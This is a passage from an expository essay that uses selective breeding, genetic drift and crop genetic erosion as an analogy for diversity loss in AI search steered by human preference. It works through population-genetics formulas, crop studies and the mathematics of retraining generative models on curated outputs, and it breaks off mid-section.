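# Selective breeding and genetic erosion as an analogy for AI search steered by human preference

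## Breeding, preference-driven search and the argument that links them

Selective breeding means choosing which plants or animals reproduce, according to traits people want. It has produced heavier cattle, larger ears of maize and several hundred kinds of dog. But breeders who kept only the stock they liked often reduced its genetic variation, and some of those breeds and crops became sickly, or so alike that one disease could ruin them all.

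Some AI systems now develop in a similar way. A program produces a batch of candidates, such as images, passages of text or tasks for a simulated robot. People, or a model trained to imitate their choices, select the candidates they prefer, and the program builds the next batch from those. This process is called preference-driven search. Several such systems aim at open-ended search, which has no fixed goal and is supposed to keep producing new and interesting things, so it fails completely if the candidates lose their variety.

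So the history of breeding looks like a warning to people who run these searches. How well that warning applies depends on why herds and crops lose variation, which takes some genetics to explain.

### How a herd loses variation

Genes come in different versions, called variants or alleles. In Labrador retrievers, one pigment gene has a black variant and a brown one. Each dog carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. This pair is its genotype, and the coat people see is its appearance, or phenotype. A dog with one black and one brown copy looks black because the black variant masks the brown one. If two such dogs mate, about a quarter of their puppies are brown (leaving aside a separate gene that makes some Labradors yellow). A breeder who chooses dogs by eye therefore selects genotypes only indirectly, through appearance.

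Heterozygosity (H) is the chance that two gene copies drawn at random from a population differ. If variant i makes up a share pᵢ of the copies, H = 1 − Σpᵢ². A kennel with equal numbers of copies of the black and brown variants has H = 0.5. With nine black copies to every brown one, H is 0.18, and it falls to zero when the last brown copy disappears.

Selection is a consistent difference in who gets to reproduce. For example, a shepherd who breeds only from the ewes with the heaviest fleeces makes the variants behind heavy fleeces more common. Genetic drift needs no preference, because each generation is a finite sample of the one before and some variants are lost by chance. The biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to rare surnames vanishing from small villages with nothing working against them. In an idealised population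 with n gene copies, drift reduces expected heterozygosity from H₀ to H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t generations. Ten animals carry twenty copies and lose 5% of their heterozygosity per generation, so about half is gone after fourteen generations. Five hundred animals lose less than 2% over the same period.

Real herds rarely match the idealised ones, because a few animals usually do most of the breeding. Effective population size (Ne) corrects for this by giving the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by drift as fast as the real one. A herd of one bull and a hundred cows has 101 animals, but every calf gets half its genes from the bull. The standard formula for unequal numbers of males and females, 4 × males × females ÷ (males + females), gives this herd an Ne of about four.

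A breeder who uses only the best-looking bull selects for whatever makes him good-looking, but also speeds up random genetic drift at every other gene, including genes for immunity or fertility that nobody was considering.

A bottleneck is a period in which few individuals reproduce, as when five animals survive a hard winter and refound the herd. Those five carry ten copies of each gene and keep, on average, 90% of the old herd's heterozygosity. But a variant that made up 1% of the old herd's copies has about a 90% chance of being absent from the ten. Heterozygosity mostly measures common variants, so it can stay high after most of the rare ones have gone.

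Inbreeding is mating between relatives. A puppy whose parents are brother and sister has a one-in-four chance, at any given gene, of inheriting two copies of the same ancestral copy. This matters because many harmful variants show only when an animal has two copies, just as the brown coat does. Small populations become inbred even if nobody plans it, because eventually only relatives are left to mate with.

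Genetic erosion, the loss of gene variants or whole local varieties over time, is easy to confuse with genetic uniformity, which means that most of what people grow or keep at a given time shares the same genes. If a country once had a hundred local barleys and now has seventy, it has suffered erosion, even though its fields may still be varied. Had it kept all hundred but sown only one, with the rest in a seed store, its fields would be uniform without any erosion so far. An epidemic can wreck uniform fields by next summer, whereas a country may notice erosion only decades later, when a plant breeder needs a variant that has vanished.

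### Three forms of preference-driven search

In interactive evolution, a person chooses which candidates will breed. *Evolutionary Image Transition and Painting Using Random Walks* (2020) traces the idea to the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose work inspired Karl Sims to build a system in 1991 in which an artist chose among images treated as organisms able to "breed and grow". *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual procedure. The user sees a panel of perhaps three rows of four images and selects some as parents. The software mates, recombines and mutates the code behind them, shows the offspring, and repeats the process until the user is satisfied. The user replaces the objective function, the formula a program would otherwise use to score candidates. This is useful when nobody can write down what makes a picture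 good.

People judge images slowly. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020) reports that a screen typically shows 16 to 25 images. Users can compare only a few offspring properly in each generation, which keeps the population small, and they soon tire, which limits the number of generations. A small population loses variation to drift quickly, but a short run leaves less time for that loss.

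*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images and built on one another's results. Each screen holds fifteen images, including exact copies of the parents from the previous round, and a session runs for twenty generations. If the user picks a single parent, everything on the next screen descends from that one image. In breeding terms, doing this every round creates a bottleneck of one individual per generation. All the variety on the new screen has to come from mutation, but the software has a setting that cattle breeders lack, which adjusts mutation strength from 0.01 to 1. A user can also abandon a lineage and start again from random images.

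Curated retraining changes the model itself. A generative model produces a large batch of outputs, people pick the ones they prefer, developers train the next version on the picks, and the cycle repeats. The theoretical reference point is *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), by Ferbach and colleagues. "Self-consuming" refers to a model that learns from its own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) says that, in the earlier result, picking implicitly optimises people's taste if that taste stays fixed, with the risk that existing biases grow. "Implicitly" means that nobody has to write the preference down or build it into a score.

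*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a small example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the runs without sabotage, the retrained model produced a growing share of airplanes, the class ranked highest by the experiment's preferences. This resembles selective breeding. But a breeder's taste can shift as the animals change, and a user's taste can shift as the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models how users' preferences and the model alter each other, and lists drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity among the risks.

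The remaining form replaces the person with a model that has learned to judge what is interesting. *OMNI* (2023) notes that nobody has managed to define "interesting" in a formula. It instead uses a foundation model, a large model trained on a huge amount of human-made data, on the theory that such a model has learned what people find interesting. The model's judgements help decide which tasks an AI agent should learn next.

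The follow-up system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), generates new tasks as program code and keeps an archive, a stored collection of past candidates that the search can return to. For each new task, it retrieves a set number of the most similar tasks from the archive, and a model evaluates whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The system uses this second check because the task generator cannot process the whole archive at once, and because foundation models are often better at evaluating solutions than at producing good ones. The rebuilt Picbreeder also uses a model to make its selections, in this case one that handles both images and text.

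OMNI-EPIC differs from breeding in one way that weakens the comparison. Its instructions to the judging model count novelty, surprise and diversity as marks of interest, whereas dog-show judges do not reward dogs for looking unlike their breed.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the warning runs like this:

1. Repeated selection by taste removes variety.
2. It carries unseen harmful traits along with the ones people chose.
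3. A uniform population shares its weaknesses, so whatever defeats one member can defeat nearly all.
4. Variety, once lost, is hard to recover.
5. Preference-driven search works the same way as selective breeding in the respects that produce these results.

Therefore preference-driven search, too, becomes narrow and fragile.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims about plants and animals that biologists can check. They describe tendencies, so a counterexample weakens them without refuting them. Only premise 5 is about AI. It makes four separate claims, because a search might resemble breeding in how it loses variety but differ completely in how hard the loss is to undo.

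The conclusion also has two parts, "narrow" and "fragile", which require different support. The first requires evidence that variety is lost and, if the narrowness is to last, that it is hard to recover. The second also requires evidence that harmful traits were carried along unnoticed or that all the survivors share a weakness. A search that produces only excellent airplanes can be narrow without being fragile.

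Premise 1 is also ambiguous about whether it means variety within one lineage or across all of them. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work of philosophy that uses dogs as its main example of artificial selection, quotes a biologist on their "exuberant diversity" as proof of how far selection can push a species beyond its starting point. That description fits dogs as a whole, but each breed can still be genetically poor, since a breeder can make greyhounds and pugs more different from each other while making pugs more alike. Anyone who applies premise 1 to an AI search has to say which kind of variety they mean.

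Various people have compared AI training with breeding or with evolution more broadly. Sims borrowed the vocabulary. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection is. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, open with Darwin's remark that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will "almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure", and they apply an equation from evolutionary biology to the training of language models. Gilestro has taken the genetics furthest. He treats each capability or fact in a model as the counterpart of a gene variant, and measures diversity with the same H as above. In his simplest case, a new model learns only from a sample of its predecessor's output, and the mathematics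 is exactly that of drift. This case doesn't include preference, so it addresses how finite sampling affects variety but not what preference adds.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection as unproductive for AI. It argues that companies choose what keeps them competitive, which is seldom what they would choose on reflection, so the market determines what is selected more than human preference does. That may well be right about which traits win, but it does little to weaken the argument about variety, because drift does not depend on who does the choosing. A herd with one bull has an effective population size (Ne) of about four, whatever the reason for choosing that bull.

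### When a likeness counts

Premise 5 rests on an analogy, and counting resemblances is not a reliable way to tell good analogies from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates the problem with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, behaves logically just like "is the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that line segments of equal length do too, because the logical similarity has nothing to do with why swans flock.

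John Maynard Keynes introduced the usual terms for analyzing arguments by analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on them in 1966. The positive analogy is the set of features known to hold on both sides, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features known on the familiar side but not yet known to be present or absent on the other. The argument's conclusion comes from this neutral set. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Orbits and rotation were part of the positive analogy, and life was part of the neutral analogy.

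Hesse required more of an analogy than a long list of shared features. Those features must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred in the new one, and the known differences between the cases must not include any essential property or cause. Her causal condition is a little too strict as a general rule. Benjamin Franklin noted a dozen similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity and correctly predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those similarities and the attraction to points.

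The philosopher Paul Bartha later loosened the requirement. In his account, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the projected one in the familiar case, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. It must also be possible for the same connection to hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. For breeding, the connection is causal and well understood, so the stricter requirement is the right one to use here.

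A similarity between two cases can count against the conclusion of an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer ancient Mars did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars despite the closer match. Similarly, some pigeon fanciers and some users of interactive evolution prize oddities, which is a reason to expect less loss of variety.

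The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test of this kind works, because whether an analogy holds depends on facts specific to the cases compared. In practice, his advice and Bartha's both require listing what causes each bad result in a herd or crop, then checking whether an AI search has the same cause.

| Result in breeding | What produces it | What an AI search would have to share |
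|---|---|---|
| Variety falls | Few parents supply each generation, and new variants arrive slowly | Each round builds on few candidates, and fresh variation does not make up the loss |
| Harmful traits spread unseen | The breeder sees appearance only, and wanted and unwanted traits travel together | The chooser sees only part of what changes, and some unjudged property tends to accompany the liked ones |
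| One disease ruins most of the stock | Individuals share the variants that leave them open to it | The systems in use share the flaw that makes them fail |
| The loss lasts | No living or stored stock carries the missing variant | No archive, earlier version or outside data contains it |

Many differences become irrelevant once the question takes this form. Images have no chromosomes and language models have no mothers, but neither fact affects anything in the middle column. Three other differences do affect it. The mutation rate in AI search can be adjusted, whereas slow mutation is part of why herds cannot replace what they lose. A judging model can be instructed to reward novelty, and an archive is more like a seed store than a herd. Any of these could be what Bartha would call a critical difference. They vary between systems, so premise 5 could easily be true of curated retraining and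 false of OMNI-EPIC.

Even an analogy that passes the test proves little by itself. When Darwin argued from breeding to natural selection, he claimed only, in a letter of 1860, that the comparison made his hypothesis "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", enough to justify seeing whether it explained the facts. Until it is checked against experiments, the breeder's warning deserves about as much confidence. Gilestro's table of correspondences between genetics and AI is a useful model for the next step because it marks which ones he derived mathematically, which he measured in trained systems and which remain hypotheses. Even the match with drift was inexact when he trained real networks. Two kinds of sequence generator lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, and an image model lost it faster.

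## How much variation domestication and plant breeding removed

Farmers have selected plants for about ten thousand years, so crops are the longest-running test of premise 1, that repeated selection removes variety. *Plant Biodiversity and Genetic Resources Matter!* (Ebert and Engels, 2020) summarises a scheme by van de Wouw and colleagues that divides crop history into three bottlenecks. During domestication, early farmers brought only part of a wild species into their fields. During dispersal, people carried a crop to a new region as a small sample of seed or even a single plant, as with South American coffee. During modernisation, in the twentieth century, farmers replaced landraces, the local varieties that farming families had grown and reselected for generations, with a few high-yielding varieties from professional breeders.

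People began to speak of "genetic erosion" during modernisation. In *Crop Genetic Diversity under the CGIAR Lens*, Fenzi traces the term to a 1967 conference at the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome. The conference record includes a warning that uniform new varieties were displacing the old ones.

Not all of this history is evidence about selection, because having few founders also removes variation by chance. A single founder with two copies of each gene passes on at most two variants of it and, on average, half of the old population's heterozygosity, regardless of the plant's quality. Judging premise 1 therefore requires separating the variation lost by chance from the variation lost to selection.

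### Drift and selective sweeps

Drift wears down a crop by the same formula as a herd, and that formula follows from a short argument. Take an idealised population of Ne plants, or 2Ne gene copies, and draw two copies at random from the next generation. With probability 1/(2Ne), both descend from the same parental copy and are therefore identical. Otherwise they descend from two different parental copies, which differ with probability H(t), the heterozygosity of the parents' generation. So

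H(t + 1) = (1 − 1/(2Ne)) × H(t)

and, counting from generation 0,

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

With an effective population size (Ne) of 50, a population keeps 99% of its heterozygosity each generation, so about 82% (0.99²⁰) remains after 20 generations. Losing half takes roughly 1.4 × Ne generations. The formula leaves out mutation, selection and crosses with outside plants. Mutation adds very little in 20 generations, but a few outside crosses can reverse the loss.

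Selection removes variation more locally. Suppose a mutation in one wheat plant makes its grain easier to thresh. Farmers save the seed, and eventually every plant in the region carries the mutation. Each plant also carries some of the chromosome on which the mutation first appeared, because parents pass on DNA in long blocks. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when a plant makes pollen or egg cells, gradually trims the block. But the part that remains when the mutation reaches every plant has replaced all other versions of the genes it contains. Geneticists call this a selective sweep.

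Every modern bread wheat whose grain comes free of its husk carries a mutation called Q, inherited from a single ancestor, according to *Pangenomics and Crop Genome Adaptation in a Changing Climate* (Petereit, Bayer and colleagues, 2022).

Drift lowers heterozygosity by the same expected proportion across the whole genome, whereas a sweep lowers it most around the favoured gene. The affected region is wide if the favoured variant spread quickly or if recombination had little effect, as in wheat and barley, which mostly pollinate themselves. *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding* (Fu, 2015) summarises Fu's earlier review of 23 molecular studies of bred crops, which reported only minor losses of diversity across the genome as a whole but substantial losses in individual chromosome segments. That pattern suggests sweeps, although drift also produces some unevenness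 by chance.

In practice, selection and drift act together, as they do in a herd with one bull. Fu collects several maize experiments in which breeders selected within the same population for many generations. Labate and colleagues tracked DNA markers in two such populations and found that about 40% of the heterozygosity was lost after 12 generations. If drift alone had caused this loss, the decay formula would give an Ne of only about 12. In tropical maize, Solomon and colleagues found that 33% of the variants disappeared after 11 generations, while variance within the population fell by only 18%. The variance fell less because rare variants, which tend to be lost first, contribute little to it.

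The longest experiment of this kind has run in Illinois since 1896, with researchers selecting maize for the protein and oil content of its grain. Between generations 65 and 91, the line selected for high protein lost 36% of the heterozygosity it had at generation 65, and the line selected for low protein lost 23%. Two lines in which researchers had reversed the direction of selection lost 10% and 3% over 22 generations. All four lines lost variation, but the rates differed too much for a single figure to describe how much variation selection removes.

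### Losses in maize, soybean and local varieties

Maize descends from teosinte, a wild Mexican grass. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* (Allaby, Ware and Kistler, 2018) cites a 2012 genome comparison by Hufford and colleagues, which found that maize has about 83% of teosinte's nucleotide diversity. Nucleotide diversity is the average proportion of DNA positions at which two sequences from a sample differ, and is similar to H. A 17% loss is modest for a plant that farmers changed so drastically. A population with an Ne of 50 would lose as much through drift alone in under twenty generations.

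Soybean is the usual example of loss through dispersal. Petereit and colleagues report that Chinese farmers developed about 45,000 landraces, of which American breeding programmes used only 80. Brazilian breeders then started from a selection of the American lines. More than 99% of the landraces went unused in the American programmes, but a small sample can carry most of the common variation. Soybeans mostly pollinate themselves, so each line breeds nearly true and counts as roughly one copy of each gene. Eighty lines drawn at random would keep almost 99% of the heterozygosity. Rare variants would be lost much more often. One found in 1% of landraces would have a 45% chance of being absent from the sample, and one found in 0.1% a 92% chance.

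The real loss was probably larger, because breeders did not choose the founders at random or use them equally. Petereit and colleagues report that two bred varieties, Williams and Lee, represent more than 90% of the soybean diversity in the United States.

They also compare dispensable genes, which some plants of a species have and others lack. These make up 10.2% of gene content in wild soybean, 9.1% in landraces and 8.7% in modern cultivars. On this measure, the step from wild plant to landrace removed almost three times as much as modern breeding did. For tomato, the figures are 21.0% in the wild relative, 18.6% in landraces and 16.1% in heirloom varieties, so the two losses were about equal. Many dispensable genes help plants resist disease or cope with stress, and a breeder selecting for yield in a well-tended field may not notice their loss.

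For the replacement of landraces, the widest survey is a review that covers studies published between 1939 and 2021. Khoury (2021), in *Crop genetic erosion*, gives these counts:

| What researchers studied | Studies | Report loss | Report diversity maintained | Report increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landraces on farms | 139 | 120 (86%) | 47 (34%) | 33 (24%) |
| Modern cultivars | 105 | 71 (68%) | 46 (44%) | 50 (48%) |
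| Wild relatives of crops | 33 | 30 (91%, some of it predicted) | 6 (18%) | 5 (15%) |

The rows add up to more than 100% because one study can find losses in one place and gains in another. The 86% is a share of studies, not of diversity lost, and a study of a few villages that dropped one variety counts as much as a study of a national collapse. Researchers may also prefer to work where they already suspect a loss.

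Some of the studies that report loss found genetic erosion, meaning that landraces disappeared or became less varied internally. Others found only growing uniformity, because fewer farmers grew a landrace or it covered less land. Most landrace studies relied on surveys rather than DNA, and half covered 28 years or less. Still, reports of loss outnumber reports of increase 120 to 33, and bias seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Khoury concludes that landrace diversity continues to decline, although farmers still grow a substantial amount of it.

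*Research highlights* (2023) summarises work by Jurado and colleagues on Fabada, a Spanish class of bean. They found that the beans farmers grow now had lost diversity compared with a collection that a regional research service had maintained for thirty years, and that modern cultivars could not account for the loss.

### Whether domestication was a sharp bottleneck

The same total loss of diversity since domestication could have happened quickly or slowly. By the decay formula, a population with an Ne of 27 loses 17% of its heterozygosity in ten generations, and one with an Ne of 24,000 loses the same amount in nine thousand generations. The traditional account resembles the first case, with diversity falling sharply after a few early farmers took a few wild plants. It is hard to tell when the loss happened from wild relatives and modern crops alone, but plants from archaeological sites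 can help.

Allaby and colleagues started from a problem with the traditional account. Archaeological remains suggest that selection during domestication was weak. In maize, for example, the selection coefficient (s), a favoured variant's reproductive advantage, was about 0.015. In small populations, drift outweighs weak selection. For a recessive variant in a cross-pollinating plant, they calculate that the two forces are equally strong when Ne × s is about 63, which for maize means an Ne of about 4,220. Selection could prevail only in a considerably larger population. So if domestication had reduced maize to a few hundred plants, it is unclear how farmers could have domesticated it. The problem is smaller for self-pollinating crops, where the threshold for Ne × s is 3.5.

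They then measured how many DNA positions within a single plant carry two different variants, comparing modern wild plants, ancient remains and modern crops. The ancient barley was five 6,000-year-old grains from Yoram Cave, and the ancient maize was 2,000-year-old remains from Turkey Pen. For sorghum they used earlier measurements by Smith and colleagues. *Genomic, Transcriptomic and Epigenomic Tools to Study the Domestication of Plants* dates those samples to between 1,800 and 100 years ago.

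Sorghum, barley and maize showed no sharp early drop in heterozygosity. Sorghum lost it at a roughly constant rate, and barley hardly changed. Some maize from northern Mexico and the United States was more heterozygous than teosinte, even though maize as a whole has less nucleotide diversity.

Those two findings about maize can both be true because wild teosinte is divided into local populations. Suppose one valley contains only variant A and the next contains only variant B. Across both valleys, H is 0.5, but every individual plant has two identical copies. If farmers cross plants from the two valleys, the crop will be more heterozygous than either wild population. But teosinte populations that never contributed to maize raise the wild total, so the measured loss from all teosinte to maize includes some variation that maize never had.

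Allaby and colleagues propose that farmers reduced diversity gradually through many small founding events. One model for sorghum assumes that growers set aside a quarter of each harvest as seed. Gradual loss would fit premise 1 better than a single crash does, because it would come from repeated farming practice rather than an accident at the start. Barley and northern maize fit this account badly, though, since thousands of years of selection removed hardly any of their heterozygosity.

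The ancient DNA evidence has gaps. Farming in the Near East is several thousand years older than the barley from Yoram Cave, so diversity could have dipped early and later crosses with wild barley could have restored it. Allaby and colleagues also had to use today's wild plants as a stand-in for the wild plants of the time. *Ancient DNA reveals the timing and persistence of organellar genetic bottlenecks* (Wales, Akman and colleagues, 2018) reports bottlenecks in sunflower over 3,000 years of domestication and improvement. That result concerns DNA in organelles such as chloroplasts, which plants usually inherit from only one parent. Fewer copies pass to each generation, so drift acts faster on this DNA than on the rest of the genome. A sharp bottleneck at domestication therefore remains possible for some crops, but a modern crop's lower diversity than its wild relatives is not enough to show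 that one occurred.

### Modern varieties and the Dutch tomato

Van de Wouw and colleagues pooled the results of 44 papers on eight field crops in a meta-analysis and found that the diversity of the varieties breeders released dipped by about 6% but did not decline steadily. One would expect a steady decline, because modern breeders select intensively, often within a narrow range of stock. Twenty-six of the papers dealt with wheat.

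Accounts of that dip differ slightly. Fu places it before the 1960s, with diversity rising afterwards. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* (Schouten, Tikunov and colleagues, 2019) attributes the 6% to wheat, with diversity lowest from the 1960s to the 1980s and recovering in the 1990s. It adds that the other seven crops also dipped in the 1960s but recovered sooner.

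Studies of particular wheats disagree too. *Genetic Diversity Revealed by Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Markers* reports that durum wheat, the kind used for pasta, lost diversity in the 1960s and 1970s and then regained it. *How Important Are Genetic Diversity and Cultivar Uniformity in Wheat?* (Metakovsky, Melnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that variation in gliadins, storage proteins in the grain, stayed high throughout the twentieth century. But *Detection of breeding signatures in wheat using a linkage disequilibrium-corrected mapping approach* suggests that German winter wheats registered since 2000 are less varied than older ones.

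Fu suspects that study design hides some of the losses. Many studies combine varieties from several breeding programmes, so each programme could be narrowing while the combined sample stays diverse. Researchers also cannot sample old varieties that nobody kept, so the past looks less diverse than it was. These are good reasons to doubt that breeding preserves diversity within a programme. They matter less to a farmer choosing seed, who can choose among the different programmes' varieties.

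Schouten and colleagues randomly picked ninety tomato varieties introduced for Dutch commercial greenhouses between 1950 and 2016. They took about twelve per decade so that recent decades would not look more diverse just because breeders had released more varieties. They grew all ninety in 2017, read 7,661 DNA markers in each, and calculated H for every marker within each decade.

Average H was low in the 1950s and lower in the 1960s. It rose from the 1970s onward, eventually reaching about eight times its 1960s level. By the same index, 129 vintage tomatoes (landraces and heirlooms) had about a third of the diversity of 385 ancestral plants, and the varieties of the 1960s had a tenth. Recent varieties had nearly as much diversity as the ancestral plants.

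Tomato breeders did this through introgression, which means they crossed tomatoes with wild relatives and kept selected pieces of wild DNA in the offspring. From the 1970s, pressure to use less pesticide led them to bring in genes for disease resistance. Around 1990, the German press began calling watery Dutch tomatoes *Wasserbomben*, or water bombs, and exports to Germany collapsed. Breeders responded by working on flavour, colour and size. Before 1980, most varieties had fruit weighing between 50 and 100 grams, but later ones ranged from cherry tomatoes under 25 grams to fruit of up to 300 grams. So consumers' taste helped increase variety, though breeders needed wild species to do it. On average, 28% of the genome in current varieties differs from the standard tomato of the 1950s and 1960s, and Schouten and colleagues attribute those differences to introgression.

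H can rise eightfold without an eightfold rise in the number of useful variants, because introgressed DNA arrives in large blocks. In the modern variety Merlice, a gene for resistance to tomato mosaic virus came with a block of wild DNA that covers 79% of chromosome 9, so introducing one gene changed many markers at once. The share of varieties carrying this introgression rose from 58% in the 1970s to 93% in the 2010s, which looks like a sweep in progress. The block added diversity when it was new, but it will add none once every variety has two copies of it.

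The marker set was designed around cultivated tomato and one close wild relative, so it probably misses some variation from more distant species, and the true increase could be larger than the measured one. But tomatoes are an extreme case, since variation in the field crops in the meta-analysis changed by only a few per cent.

### Where the 75% figure comes from

Public documents often report much greater losses. Khoury quotes an FAO statement from 1993 that since 1900 "about 75 percent of the genetic diversity among agricultural crops has been lost". Others have repeated the figure widely, sometimes inaccurately. *Genetic erosion gets worse (2011)* found it in a European Commission paper that dated the loss from 1990, making a loss over most of a century appear to have happened in about twenty years. A later document criticised in *Building the SDGs on dodgy premises (2017)* took the figure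 from an FAO training manual.

The 75% figure is not based on a global count, because nobody has done one. *100% sure that 75% is incorrect* explains that a count would require listing every lost variety of every crop in every country, removing duplicate names, and dividing by the number that once existed. The post suggests that the figure is probably an extrapolation from a single, unrepresentative data point, but allows that it could be right.

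A related claim, that 97% of old American vegetable varieties are extinct, at least has a traceable source. For the 1990 book *Shattering*, Cary Fowler and Pat Mooney took the varieties in American seed catalogues of 1903 and checked how many the national seed store still held in 1983. *Twice as much conserved, or about the same extinct? (2009)* notes that the store held 597 of the 8,045 varieties, which is about 7.4%, not the 3% the claim implies. The comparison also covers only one store, and a variety missing from it might have survived in a garden or another collection.

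Even an accurate count of varieties would not measure genetic diversity directly. Suppose a country has 100 pure-breeding varieties and loses 75 of them at random. The remaining 25 would keep, on average, about 97% of the heterozygosity across varieties, but a variant found in only one of the original 100 would have a 75% chance of being lost. A claim that "75% of diversity" has disappeared therefore means little unless we know what was counted.

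### The form of premise 1 that fits the crops

Illinois maize and Dutch tomatoes both went through decades of deliberate selection. The maize lines lost heterozygosity while the tomatoes gained it, and the main difference is that tomato breeders kept bringing in DNA from other species. So selection doesn't always reduce variety overall. The crop evidence supports the narrower premise that repeated selection removes variety from a population that receives little or no new DNA from outside. The loss is faster when each generation has fewer parents, and greatest around the genes people favour.

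If thousands of farmers replace their landraces, or traditional local varieties, with the same few cultivars, fields across the countryside become more uniform even if breeders' own stock stays diverse. This uniformity can leave many fields vulnerable to the same disease. The 1970 corn blight spread through American maize because so many fields had the same genetic weakness.

For AI systems, then, it matters whether anything new enters between rounds. The simplest form of curated retraining adds nothing new, so it resembles the Illinois maize more than the Dutch tomatoes.

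## The same loss in models retrained on the outputs people prefer

The image generator Midjourney answers each request with four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, collects only the enlarged pictures, so developers who train a model on it are training on the pictures users picked. If users then pick among the new model's pictures, and developers train on those picks too, the images go through rounds of selection much as the Illinois maize did.

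*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, by Ferbach and colleagues, starts from this example and works out mathematically where such a loop ends.

### Picking and retraining, step by step

Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The current model produces K outputs. At Midjourney, K is 4.
2. A person picks one of them. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the person likes it. The chance of picking x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K outputs.
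3. After many such picks, developers train the next model on the picks alone.

Under the rule in step 2, people usually choose the output they like more, but not always. We call w = e^r the weight of an output. People choose an output of weight 1.5 over one of weight 1 in 60% of pairings, because 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of picture, familiar and unfamiliar, in equal numbers, and the familiar kind wins 60% of pairings. Let p be the familiar share, and let people choose between two pictures at a time. Both pictures are familiar with probability p², and then a familiar one is sure to win. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the familiar one wins 60% of the time. The familiar share of the picks, and so of the next model's output, is

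p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

| Rounds | Familiar share | Heterozygosity (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.03 |

When people only mildly prefer familiar pictures, hardly anyone would notice a difference after one round of retraining, but after ten rounds only one picture in nine is unfamiliar.

Offering people more candidates speeds this up. With four pictures, the familiar share reaches 57.5% after one round. With a very large number, it reaches 60% after one round and 98% after ten, because each round then multiplies an output's share by its weight and divides by the average weight.

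### Selection uses up the variation it works on

The central result in Ferbach and colleagues is a lower bound on how much the average weight rises in each round:

new average of w ≥ old average of w + ((K − 1)/K) × (variance of w) ÷ (highest w)

So the guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance in how well people like the current outputs. They prove that the average rises to the highest weight available at the start, while the variance falls to zero. In the two-kinds example, each gain is exactly 0.4 times the variance. The first round has a variance of 0.0625 and raises the average by 0.025. By the tenth round, the variance has fallen to 0.024, and the next gain is about 0.010.

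Biologists have known a similar result since 1930, when Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness (strictly, the part of the variance that offspring reliably inherit). In the simplest case, organisms copy themselves exactly, and fitness is the number of offspring. Average fitness then rises each generation by the variance divided by the average. The retraining loop with very many candidates obeys the same equation, with weight in place of offspring:

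new average of w = (average of w²) ÷ (average of w) = average of w + (variance of w) ÷ (average of w)

A shepherd can breed for heavier fleeces only while some sheep have heavier fleeces than others, and selection removes those differences. Similarly, retraining a model on the pictures people pick can improve its output only while people prefer some of its pictures to others, and the retraining removes the differences they choose between.

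But the variance that disappears is variance in reward, and outputs with the same reward can still differ. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, if the first model gives some probability to the outputs people like best, the loop converges to all the outputs tied for the highest reward, in the proportions the first model gave them. Someone who loves pictures of airplanes and has no opinion on their colour will end up with only airplanes, in the same mix of colours as the first model's airplanes.

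A herd with one bull loses more variety, because drift also removes variation in traits the breeder had no preference about. Curated retraining can draw on thousands of picks per round, so it need not have that bottleneck. In this model, premise 1 (repeated selection by taste removes variety) holds only for features that affect people's choices or tend to accompany features that do.

Exact ties are probably rare in practice, though. If blue airplanes win even 51% of pairings against red ones, the blue share still rises from 50% to 89%, but over about a hundred rounds instead of ten.

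Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of the human chooser. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, of which the procedure kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts.

Their second experiment is more interesting because its reward was not tied to any particular class. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, so it favoured images that were easy to recognise. Because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, the class shares became steadily more unequal. A person who wanted only clear pictures would have narrowed the range of subjects without meaning to.

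### What the proof assumes

These results depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

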